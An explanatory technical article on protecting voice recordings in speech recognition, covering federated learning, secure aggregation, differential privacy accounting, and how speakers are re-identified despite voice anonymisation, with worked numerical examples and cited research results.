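# Privacy of voice recordings, and what federated learning and differential privacy cost in speech recognition accuracy

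## Speech recognition, federated learning and differential privacy explained

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) uses a trained model to convert recorded speech into text. Dictation software, phone assistants and smart speakers rely on it. Training on recordings of real users improves the models but creates privacy risks. A recording carries the speaker's identity as well as their words, along with clues to their age, health, accent and mood, and a trained model can retain parts of its training data.

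The two main techniques for training on such recordings without exposing the people who made them are federated learning (FL) and differential privacy (DP). Federated learning keeps the recordings away from the company that trains the model by leaving them on the devices, or with the organisations that hold them, and sending only changes to the model. Differential privacy adds enough random noise during training to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result, which limits what anyone can work out about that person from the finished model. In speech recognition, the main drawback of both techniques is that the model gets more words wrong.

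### From sound to text

A microphone produces thousands of air-pressure readings per second. Most speech recognisers don't use these readings directly, so software first converts them into a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard method. A window 25 milliseconds wide moves over the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each step the software computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. One second of speech becomes about 100 columns of 80 numbers, which are called audio features.

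The encoder, a neural network with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), turns those columns into internal representations, which a decoder turns into text. In one common and simple design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model assigns a probability to each letter and to a "blank" at every time step. Software then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so that "hh-e-ll-l-oo" becomes "hello". Some systems add a language model, which scores how plausible a sequence of words is. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023) notes that many modern recognisers do without one.

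Developers usually train large speech recognisers in two stages. They first train the encoder on vast amounts of public audio, then attach a new decoder and fine-tune the two together on a smaller dataset from the field of use (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*). The sensitive recordings tend to be in that smaller dataset, so developers usually apply privacy measures there.

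The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "please call doctor meyer about the test results on friday", which is ten words, and the recogniser prints "please call doctor mayor about test results on next friday". It got one word wrong (mayor), lost one (the) and made one up (next):

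WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%

A lower WER is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because words the system invents count as errors. WER gives every word equal weight, so the lost "the" counts as much as the mangled surname, although only the surname error would send the call to the wrong person. Researchers report both absolute and relative changes, so a rise from 5% to 6% may appear as an increase of one percentage point or of 20%.

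### One round of federated averaging

To train a recogniser, software compares the recogniser's transcript of a recording with the correct one. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers describing how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. This usually happens in a data centre that holds all the recordings.

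In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed training a model on the devices that hold the data. For example, a toy model with a single parameter, currently 2.00, could be trained on three phones, with 10 recordings on Ana's, 30 on Ben's and 60 on Chloe's.

1. The server picks the three phones for this round and sends them the current value, 2.00.
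2. Each phone trains on its own recordings, possibly passing over them several times. Ana's phone ends at 2.40, Ben's at 2.20, Chloe's at 1.90.
3. Each phone reports its change, the client update: +0.40, +0.20 and −0.10.
4. The server averages the updates, weighted by the number of recordings: (10 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.20 − 60 × 0.10) / 100 = +0.04.
5. The shared model moves to 2.04, and the next round starts with a new selection of phones.

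Chloe's phone has the most weight because it holds most of the data; with equal weights the average would have been about +0.17. Training a real model repeats this arithmetic for each of its millions of parameters. The local training in step 2 reduces communication, since uploads from phones are slow or expensive. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with a method that synchronises after every gradient step.

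One of their conditions for recommending the method was that the correct answer comes from the user's behaviour, as on a keyboard, where the word somebody types is its own label. Speech fits this condition badly because a recording has no transcript until a person or another model writes one. Experiments avoid this problem by using a public dataset that already has transcripts and treating each speaker as a separate phone.

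### What the server can read

In plain federated averaging, the server's operator receives each phone's update separately. McMahan and colleagues wrote that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". They correctly argued that an update never contains more information than the data behind it, and generally contains much less, but even that can be enough to do harm. They gave the example of a text model that only counts words, where the non-zero entries in the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Extracting information from the updates of large neural networks is harder, but researchers have since identified speakers from the updates of speech models.

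Secure aggregation prevents the operator from seeing individual updates. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for comparing such protocols, describes the widely used version by Bonawitz and colleagues. For every pair of phones, one adds a random number to its update and the other subtracts the same number, so the random numbers cancel when the updates are summed.

Each of the three phones from before multiplies its update by its number of recordings, which gives 4, 6 and −6. Ana's and Ben's phones share a mask of 50, Ana's and Chloe's share a mask of 20, and Ben's and Chloe's share a mask of 70.

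- Ana's phone sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74.
- Ben's phone sends 6 − 50 + 70 = 26.
- Chloe's phone sends −6 − 20 − 70 = −96.

The three messages add up to 4. The server divides this by the 100 recordings (a total the phones can submit in the same masked way) and gets +0.04, as before. Real masks come from a range so wide that a message of 74 would give no hint of the 4 it hides. The two phones in each pair derive their shared mask from each other's public keys, so they never send the mask itself.

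Phones can drop out, so the protocol needs more than masks that cancel. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through such a case with three users. If Ana's phone loses its connection, the server holds 26 − 96 = −70, while Ben and Chloe's true total is 0. The leftover −70 consists of the masks they shared with Ana. To remove it, the remaining phones send pieces of Ana's secret seeds, from which the server rebuilds her masks. But if Ana's message was only late, the operator can subtract her masks, which total 70, from the 74 when it arrives and get her true value, 4. To prevent this, every phone also adds a private mask. The server recovers the shared masks of a phone that dropped out, or the private mask of one that stayed.

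The server then learns only the aggregate, as *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) puts it, but the aggregate has no protection. If Ben and Chloe pool their contributions, they can subtract them from the total and recover Ana's. The finished model, built from all these totals, also goes out to users with whatever it has memorised.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with that remaining leak. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide written at Google, give the version that most work on neural networks uses. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

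Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole training run, including its random choices, and its output is the trained model. Neighbouring datasets are identical except that one has an extra record. S can be any set of models an attacker might look for, such as all models that transcribe a certain mumble as "Meyer". Adding or removing one record can raise the probability that the trained model is in S to at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. This limit holds whichever of the two datasets was used for training and whatever else the attacker knows. It also survives any later processing, so further analysis of the model cannot weaken it.

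The term δ allows for rare exceptions. In the worst case it is the chance that a given record comes out in the open, so practitioners set it well below one divided by the number of records. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of such accidents is 0.001. (The noise that neural-network training uses does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the convention stays.)

The privacy loss ε is easy to misread because it appears in an exponent. The table leaves out δ and shows two consequences of the definition for four values of ε. Pelikan and colleagues report values of 4.5 and 7.2 for speech.

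| ε | e^ε | A 50:50 guess about whether a record was in the data can become at most | A one-in-a-million guess at a secret in the record can succeed at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% certain | 0.0003% of the time |
| 4.5 | 90 | 98.9% certain | 0.009% of the time |
| 7.2 | 1,339 | 99.93% certain | 0.13% of the time |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% certain | 2.2% of the time |

Raising ε from 4.5 to 7.2 loosens the guarantee fifteenfold. An ε of 4.5 or more gives almost no guarantee against an attacker who wants to find out whether Ana's data was in the training set. But an attacker trying to guess one surname among a million equally likely ones will usually fail even at ε = 10. Much of the disagreement over acceptable values of ε depends on which of these two attackers people have in mind.

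The definition of differential privacy covers only what a trained model reveals about its training data. It does not cover consent, or what happens to a user's recordings when they dictate to a cloud service after the model is trained.

### Clipping and noise

The standard way to meet the definition with a neural network is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), as described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Noise can hide an example's contribution only if that contribution has a known maximum size, and raw gradients have no size limit. So at each step the algorithm draws a random group of examples, computes a separate gradient for each, and shrinks any gradient longer than a bound C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise (bell-curve random numbers) to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the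 planned group size and updates the model. The noise has standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) applied this to federated averaging. Each phone trains locally for several steps and then clips its whole update, so the bound applies to the user's entire contribution to that round.

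Suppose a model has only two parameters, the clipping bound C is 5, and Ana's update is (6, 8). Its length is √(36 + 64) = 10, twice the bound, so clipping halves it to (3, 4). Ben's update (−3, 0) and Chloe's (1, −2) are shorter than 5 and stay as they are. The clipped updates add up to (1, 2), while the raw ones would have added up to (4, 6). If Ana's update was large because the model handles her accent badly, clipping has discarded part of the correction she needed.

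With σ = 1, the random noise added to each coordinate of the sum has a typical size of 5, which hides the three users' signal of 1 and 2. With 3,000 users whose updates look like these, the sum is (1,000, 2,000) and the noise is still about 5. The noise only has to cover one person, however many take part, so a larger cohort, meaning more users per round, reduces the loss of accuracy.

McMahan and colleagues measured this trade-off on a model that predicts the next word of a text. Without differential privacy, the model reached 17.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. With differential privacy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it reached the same accuracy but needed an average of 5,000 users per round and roughly sixty times the computation.

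### Adding up the loss

Training takes thousands of rounds, and every round that uses Ana's data leaks a little more about it. Differential privacy can still limit the total leak because of composition, which means that several private computations on the same data are together still private, with a larger ε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy. The simplest way to bound the total ε is to add up the ε of each round.

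What keeps the sum small is random selection. Suppose one round would be private with some ε if Ana were certain to take part, but the server includes her only with probability q. Let p be the probability of some output without her. With probability 1 − q she sits the round out and the probability is p. With probability q she takes part, and it is at most e^ε × p. Together that makes at most

(1 − q) × p + q × e^ε × p = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) × p

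For ε = 1 and q = 1/100, the factor is 1.017 instead of 2.718, which corresponds to an ε of 0.017. An attacker who sees the result of the round cannot tell whether Ana was in it, and most of the time she was not. Sampling reduces ε by a smaller proportion when ε is large to begin with. With ε = 10 in a single round, the same sampling only lowers it to about 5.4.

Two thousand rounds at ε = 0.017 still add up to ε = 34, which is worthless as a guarantee. Simple addition overstates the loss because it assumes that the worst case occurs in every round. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, noise multiplier 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives 1.26. The improvement comes entirely from a better proof, since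 the training run and the noise are the same in both cases. Ponomareva and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a small ε grows in proportion to q√k/σ, where k is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles ε and doubling the noise halves it.

A larger population therefore gives stronger privacy even when the cohort stays the same size. Pelikan and colleagues calculated this for a speech model with 204,800 users per round and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. If those users come from a population of 7 million, ε is 42 after about 2,000 rounds. It falls to 7.2 with a population of 70 million. With 700 million, it is 3.7 even after 3,390 rounds. These populations are hypothetical, as the dataset had 34,753 speakers.

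Sampling lowers ε only if the selection is random, and in practice it often isn't. Phones join a round when they are charging and on wi-fi, and data centres often shuffle their data once and work through it in order. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, many papers train on shuffled data but report an ε calculated for random sampling, a practice that dates back to the experiments of Abadi and colleagues. An alternative algorithm, DP-FTRL, doesn't need random selection. It correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise, and Google has used it for production keyboard models.

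### Why noise hurts large models more

Clipping limits the length of an update as a whole, while noise is added to every coordinate separately. In a model with p parameters, the total length of the noise is about σ × C × √p, while a clipped update has length at most C. For p = 250 million, roughly the size of the model that Pelikan and colleagues trained, √p is about 15,800. With σ = 1, a cohort would need about 15,800 users for the sum of their updates to be as long as the noise, even if every update had length C and pointed in the same direction. For a model with 10 million parameters, the cohort would need about 3,200 users.

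This overstates the damage somewhat, since noise in random directions partly averages out over many rounds. But theory also suggests that noise harms larger models more. For well-behaved (convex) problems, the best achievable error on the training data grows with √p/(εn), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of records. A model with a hundred times as many parameters therefore needs ten times the data to reach the same error at the same ε. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Pelikan and colleagues found that the noise overpowered the gradients of their large speech model until they clipped each layer separately. Starting from a model pre-trained on public data also helps, because it has less left to learn from the noisy updates.

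### One recording or one person, and which server

An ε can be interpreted only once "record" is defined. In example-level DP a record is one training example, here a single recording, while in user-level DP it is everything one user contributed. If Ana dictated her address in twenty recordings, example-level DP hides any one of them, but the model can still reveal her address because the other nineteen contain it.

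An example-level guarantee can be converted into a user-level one, but the result is much weaker. If each user contributes at most k examples, an example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a user-level guarantee with kε, and δ grows by a factor of k × e^(kε). In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, k = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ become ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the user. This makes methods like that of McMahan and colleagues appealing, because they clip each user's whole update and use noise to hide it from the start.

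The noise can be added by the server or by each device. In the central model, the server receives the individual updates, clips them, adds the noise and is trusted to delete the originals. The guarantee then protects Ana from everyone who sees the resulting models, but not from the server's operator. In the local model, each device adds enough noise to protect its own message before sending it, so nobody needs to trust the server. This adds much more noise in total. With C = 5, σ = 1 and 10,000 users, a trusted server adds noise of size 5 to the sum. If every device adds noise of size 5, the noise in the sum has size 5 × √10,000 = 500.

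Secure aggregation allows a compromise. Each of the 10,000 devices adds noise of size 0.05, which amounts to 5 in the total, and the operator can read only the total. Noise of 0.05 hides almost nothing in a single update of length 5, so privacy depends on the cryptography holding and on enough devices actually adding their share of the noise.

### Why practitioners accept ε up to 10

Ponomareva and colleagues sort values of ε into three tiers: strong protection up to 1, "reasonable" protection up to 10, and weak or no formal protection above that. They acknowledge that the limit of 10 was a widespread but unwritten convention, and that it largely reflects how much accuracy complex models lose at lower values. The best private image classifier they cite, trained without extra data, reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, while the same model reached 76.8% without differential privacy.

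They do have a better argument than convenience. The definition assumes an attacker who knows every record except one and only has to answer a yes-or-no question about it. The usual analysis of DP-SGD also assumes that this attacker sees the model after every training step, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls not entirely realistic, because developers rarely release those intermediate versions. Extracting an unknown name from a finished model is far harder, as the last column of the table shows. In experiments, Ponomareva and colleagues report, example-level training at ε = 320 cut the success of attempts to extract training text from a language model fifteenfold, and even ε = 10⁹ noticeably reduced memorisation. The formal guarantee is meaningless at such values, so part of the benefit probably comes from clipping alone.

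Later evidence weakens the claim that real attacks fall well short of the bound for the yes-or-no question of whether an example was in the training data. Researchers test the claim by auditing. They plant an artificial example, called a canary, in the training data of some models but not others, and measure how reliably they can tell the models apart. In 2023 Ponomareva and colleagues still saw a large gap between such measurements and the theory when the attacker has only the final model, and they expected better proofs to lower the official ε. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, find the later record "surprisingly pessimistic". Audits now come within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. If that held for speech, a proven ε of 7.2 could correspond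 to a measured ε of 5 or more. Canaries are deliberately odd, so an ordinary recording is probably less exposed, but this may not apply to a speaker with a rare name or an unusual voice.

The tiers apply only to user-level DP, or to example-level DP where each user contributes at most one example. Liu and colleagues place their example-level ε of 10 in the "reasonable" tier, but they trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings in which each reader supplies many recordings. Even for a reader with only two recordings, the conversion above gives ε = 20.

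Finally, the software has to do what the proof assumes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that common implementations, including Meta's Opacus library, divide the noisy sum by the size of the group or by a number that depends on the size of the dataset. When one person joins, that divisor changes slightly, and so does the scale of the noise. In a model with very many parameters, an attacker can measure this scale precisely. In their audits on small datasets, more information leaked than the standard analysis permits. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing by a constant chosen without reference to the data.

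## What a voice recording reveals about the speaker

A voice recording contains information about the speaker in the words, the voice itself and the background sound. Suppose Ana phones her doctor from a railway station. Her words include her name and symptoms, and her phrasing may be distinctive. Her voice carries clues to her identity, sex, age, accent, mood and health. A platform announcement in the background reveals where she is.

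Measures that protect one of these usually don't protect the others. Cutting out Ana's name leaves her voice unchanged, and even if her voice is also disguised, the announcement remains. Researchers have worked mostly on protecting the voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) mentions station announcements as an example of a clue that needs its own protection. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots that accept sound as input inferred people's locations by combining environmental sounds with what the speakers said. The survey also notes that models with a good understanding of audio do not necessarily protect bystanders whose voices are recorded.

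### How software recognises a speaker

A speaker recognition system turns each recording into a voiceprint, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, and checks how similar two voiceprints are. Developers first train a neural network to tell apart the people in a large collection of recordings. They then discard the final layer, which picks a name from the collection, and use the numbers that fed into it as the voiceprint. These numbers can also distinguish people outside the collection. Illinois law treats voiceprints, like fingerprints, as biometric identifiers.

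Feng and colleagues divide the process into two stages. During enrolment, the system stores the voiceprint of a known person. During testing, it computes the voiceprint of a new recording and compares the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Take toy voiceprints of only two numbers. Ana's stored voiceprint is (3, 4), Ben's is (5, 0), and an unknown caller's is (4, 3). All three have length 5, so

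similarity to Ana = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

similarity to Ben = (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.80

With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the caller as Ana and rejects the caller as Ben. If the caller is Ana, raising the threshold to 0.97 would make the system reject her, and lowering it to 0.75 would let her pass as Ben. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. A high EER is good for someone who wants to stay anonymous, and at 50% an attacker does no better than guessing at random.

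On undisguised audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues measured an equal error rate (EER) of 5.72% in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (2019). Tomashenko and colleagues measured 4.6% with the 2024 system, and Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report 3.91% in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. Part of the latest drop comes from a change in the test, which now also compares men's voices with women's, and these are easier to tell apart. The 2024 figure is an average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. That test enrolled only 16 women and 13 men, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

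Longer recordings make the task easier. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, used recorded phone calls from 1,753 people. Averaging the voiceprints from five utterances on each side of the comparison gave an EER of 3.87%. The EER fell to 2.10% with fifteen utterances and a network that pooled all the audio before computing a single voiceprint.

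The danger of a 4% EER depends on the attacker's task. If an attacker already suspects that a caller is Ana, the comparison will be right 96% of the time. If the attacker instead searches a database of 10,000 voiceprints, the same threshold will usually produce a match for Ana, but also for about 400 strangers. An attacker who can also tell that the caller is a woman of about sixty with a Scottish accent could shorten that list considerably.

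### Sex, age, accent, mood and illness

General-purpose audio language models can now guess a speaker's traits from a recording. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on eight traits: age, gender, education, health, income, social stratum, weight and accent. Open-source models identified gender correctly 92.89% of the time on average and rarely refused to answer. Closed models were also vulnerable. The benchmark compared answers based on the audio with answers based on a transcript and with random guesses, to separate information in the voice from information in the words.

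Results for the social traits are harder to interpret. A model that guesses income from accent could do better than chance on average and still be wrong about a wealthy speaker with a working-class accent, who would be harmed by the mistake.

*VoxSafeBench* (2026) compared models with human listeners. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, placed speakers in the correct one of three age groups 76.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for humans. It distinguished native from non-native accents 90.0% of the time, compared with 98.5% for humans. Other models did far worse. Kimi-Audio scored 30.5% on age and 51.0% on accent, roughly what guessing would achieve if the groups were of equal size. A person listening to a call would therefore learn more than any of these models, but models can process far more calls than people can.

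Tomashenko and colleagues used a classifier that identified a speaker's mood as angry, happy, sad or neutral with an average accuracy of 71% across the four classes, where guessing would give 25%. They tested it on IEMOCAP, 12 hours of conversations between ten actors. In each round, they trained the classifier on eight actors and tested it on the other two. Ten people are too few to represent the ways people sound angry, and actors may express anger more clearly than a patient phoning a doctor's surgery.

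Illness can affect both voice and words. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and more monotonous, depression can slow and flatten it, and Alzheimer's disease may show in long pauses and missing words. Accuracy figures for detecting illness call for more caution than those for sex or accent. Collections of patients' speech are usually small, and if the patients made their recordings in a clinic and the healthy volunteers at home, a model may learn to distinguish the recording settings rather than the illness. If 90% of the speakers in a dataset are healthy, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* warns that imbalanced data could lead to unfair or unsafe medical recommendations, especially from general-purpose commercial models.

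Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms for a rare disease. Suppose it finds 90% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 100 of 10,000 callers are ill, it flags 90 of them along with 990 healthy callers, so a flagged caller has about an 8% chance of being ill. That is too low for a diagnosis, but an insurer might still act on it.

### Hiding the speaker inside the recogniser

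A speech recogniser needs the words and can mostly do without the speaker's identity. In principle, a phone could run the encoder itself, remove the identity there, and send only the encoder's output to the cloud for decoding. Srivastava and colleagues tested this design. Their method, speaker-adversarial training, attaches a second network to the encoder, a classifier that tries to name the speaker from the encoder's output. The two then train against each other:

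- The classifier adjusts its parameters to reduce L_speaker, its error in naming the speaker.
- The encoder adjusts its parameters to reduce L_words − α × L_speaker, where L_words is the transcription error. It is rewarded for good transcripts and for the classifier's mistakes, and α sets how much the mistakes count.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. During training, the classifier's gradient would normally change the encoder to make speakers easier to identify. The layer flips the gradient's sign, so the encoder changes to make them harder to identify.

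Srivastava and colleagues trained the adversarial part on about 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 speakers and measured privacy with two tests. The identification test used a classifier to name the speaker of a new recording from the same 251 people. The verification test used a speaker recognition system to compare recordings of 29 people who were not in the training data. The verification test is closer to a real attack, because a company's future users are not in its training data either.

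| What the attacker receives | Correct identification of known speakers | EER for new speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio features | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Encoder output, normal training | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder output, adversarial training, α = 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder output, adversarial training, α = 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training reduced speaker identification accuracy from 46.3% to 2.5%, but it made new speakers slightly easier to verify. The equal error rate for verification fell from 23.07% to 19.56%, with drops for both men and women. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test included only 29 speakers, but there is no sign that adversarial training protected new speakers, and it raised the word error rate by 1.6 percentage points. All of the protection for new speakers came from ordinary training for transcription,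 which discards some of the speaker's characteristics because transcription doesn't require them.

The encoder most likely learned to confuse one classifier about 251 particular voices, which it could do without removing what distinguishes voices in general. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the classifier's training task, its capacity, the number of speakers or the choice of α. Their encoder was also impractical for the phones of the time, taking 17.6 seconds on a 40-core processor to encode a 10-second recording.

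A later attempt at Samsung, *On-Device Speaker Anonymization of Acoustic Embeddings for ASR* (Jalal, Peso Parada and colleagues, 2023), used a much smaller recogniser and applied the reversal at different depths. To measure how much identity was left, the team converted the encoder's internal numbers back into audio and ran a speaker classifier on it. The classifier correctly identified 96.9% of speakers from the original audio, 86.6% from the third layer of an untreated encoder, and 64.6% from the third layer after adversarial training. Jalal and colleagues report a 33% reduction relative to the original audio, but the reduction relative to the untreated third layer is 25%.

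Sending the output of a deeper layer lowered accuracy more than adversarial training did. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 22.1% at the fifth layer and 6.4% at the seventh. In one setting, with the reversal at the tenth layer, adversarial training raised accuracy at the fifth layer from 22.1% to 70.2%. Its effect on transcription was mixed. For the model with 64.6% accuracy, WER improved from 6.14% to 5.76% on the development data but worsened from 16.28% to 17.63% on the harder test set. Jalal and colleagues tested only known speakers, so their results cannot show whether the method avoids the problem that Srivastava and colleagues found. They also showed that audio rebuilt from the encoder's output can be intelligible, so whoever receives that output may get the words as well.

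### The VoicePrivacy Challenge

Voice anonymisation takes a different approach. It produces a new recording in which someone else appears to speak the same words. The standard test is the VoicePrivacy Challenge, which academic researchers have run in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the 2024 procedure:

1. A participating team's software disguises each recording separately, so that it sounds like another speaker.
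2. The attacker has a few undisguised recordings of each suspect and a copy of the software. The attacker disguises these recordings too, so that both sides of the comparison have gone through the same process.
3. The attacker also disguises about 104,000 recordings of 921 other people and trains a speaker recognition system on them. The system can then learn which traces of a voice survive the disguise.
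4. The system scores 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers, which gives the EER.

This attacker is "semi-informed", meaning it knows the software but not the random choices the software made for a particular recording. Two tests check whether the disguised speech is still usable. One measures the WER of a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, and the other checks whether an emotion classifier can still identify the speaker's mood.

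Teams submitted 36 systems in 2024, and six reached an EER of at least 40%. The table shows some of the best results.

| System | Method | EER | WER | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undisguised speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| T9 | Voice conversion with a separate emotion encoder | 34.5% | 2.37% | 61% |
| T10-2 | Neural audio codec that separates voice from content | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
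| T8-5 | Random choice between resynthesis from text and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T8-1 | Transcription, then resynthesis from the text | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

T8-1 disguises the voice most thoroughly. It transcribes the recording with OpenAI's Whisper recogniser and synthesises new speech from the text, so nothing of the original sound remains. Its EER is close to the ideal of 50%, but the WER roughly doubles. Nearly all the emotion is lost, with emotion recognition close to the 25% expected by chance. T10-2 looks like the best compromise, but its team did not disguise the attacker's training data in the prescribed way, which may have weakened the attacker and raised the EER.

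These EERs depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) acknowledged that the official attack was not the strongest possible, because it ignored similarities in what people said and didn't use the best recognition networks. It invited teams to break seven of the systems, including four that had EERs above 40%. The best attacks lowered the EERs substantially, which shows that much of the apparent privacy had come from the weakness of the official attack. Tomashenko and colleagues give the new values as 20% or more in one passage and below 20% in another.

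The 2026 edition has a stronger attacker. Its network is pre-trained on 94,000 hours of speech, then trained on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices, and finally on the output of the system under attack. Against B5, one of the organisers' own anonymisers, it reaches an EER of 21.28%, compared with 34% in 2024. Part of the difference comes from the added pairs of men and women. *LiveAnon* (2026), which tests an anonymiser for live speech under both procedures, warns that the two years' EERs are not directly comparable. B5 provides only partial protection, and it more than doubles the WER, from 1.84% to 4.44%.

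Comparing two of the new multilingual anonymisers in the 2026 plan shows how much the rhythm and melody of speech reveal about a speaker's identity. Both transcribe a recording and resynthesise it in another voice. BM2 keeps the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing in altered form, while BM3 discards them and generates new ones from the text. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the equal error rate (EER) for speaker verification is 11.81% with BM2 and 40.54% with BM3, and a higher rate means the speaker is harder to identify. However, BM3's EER is only 22.69% for English, and its speech is harder to transcribe, with a word error rate (WER) of 21.97%, compared with 5.71% for the original recordings.

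An average EER can also hide speakers whom anonymisation doesn't protect. *You Are What You Say* (Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of three of the organisers' anonymisers by speaker. The averages were between 20% and 35%, but some speakers had EERs as low as 2%. One had an EER of 73%, which means the attacker was wrong more often than chance. Gaznepoglu and colleagues propose counting any EER above 50% as 50%, because higher values raise the average without offering useful extra protection.

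Differential privacy would give a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) applies it to the part of the speech representation that describes the voice. Its highest EER on the 2024 test was 41.2%, at a WER of 3.4%. This is close to the best systems of that year, none of which had a guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the voice, not the words, and at a WER of 3.4% nearly all of the words can still be recognized.

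### Identifying speakers by their words

Gaznepoglu and colleagues noticed that the same few people had low EERs regardless of the anonymiser. One of them read about church history and another read recipes. To test whether the words could identify these speakers, the team trained the language model BERT to match speakers using only transcripts. Its EER averaged about 35% but was 1.6% for the reader of church history.

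This is partly due to a flaw in the test. A LibriSpeech volunteer who reads several chapters of one book keeps using its vocabulary, while a phone user talks about more varied subjects. But the same flaw means that a near-perfect score in the VoicePrivacy Challenge is little evidence of protection against an attacker who identifies speakers by their words. T8-1's output preserves about 96% of the words, so the BERT attack should work on it almost as well as on the original transcripts, despite the official EER of 49.5%.

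Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, using phone calls from the Fisher collection, in which strangers discuss assigned topics. To stop the attacker from relying on the topic, they compared calls by the same person on different topics with calls by different people on the same topic. Disguising the voices through transcription and resynthesis defeated an attacker who used only the sound, but one who used only the wording could still link the calls, and did better with more utterances. People have recognisable habits of vocabulary and sentence structure, and these survive any disguise that keeps their words.

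Garg and colleagues measured this with a different anonymiser, designed for live calls. Each attacker had either five or fifteen disguised utterances on each side of the comparison.

| Attacker | EER with 5 utterances | EER with 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only, trained on ordinary speech | 43.77% | 37.59% |
| Words only | 39.55% | 28.20% |
| Voice and words, trained on ordinary speech | 37.18% | 22.63% |
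| Voice only, trained on disguised speech, with pooled audio | 15.10% | 6.96% |

With fifteen utterances, an attacker who had never trained on disguised speech recognised speakers better from their words than from their voices, and better still from both. The text model was trained on automatic transcripts with about one word in five wrong, so the attack doesn't need accurate transcripts. The most worrying result is in the last row, where an attacker with a copy of the anonymiser got within about five percentage points of the 2.10% EER for undisguised speech, using sound alone. Words are therefore only part of the problem for this anonymiser, because the disguised voice still contains a great deal that identifies the speaker. Garg and colleagues tested only one anonymiser, which gave each utterance a new voice, so the figures may differ for others.

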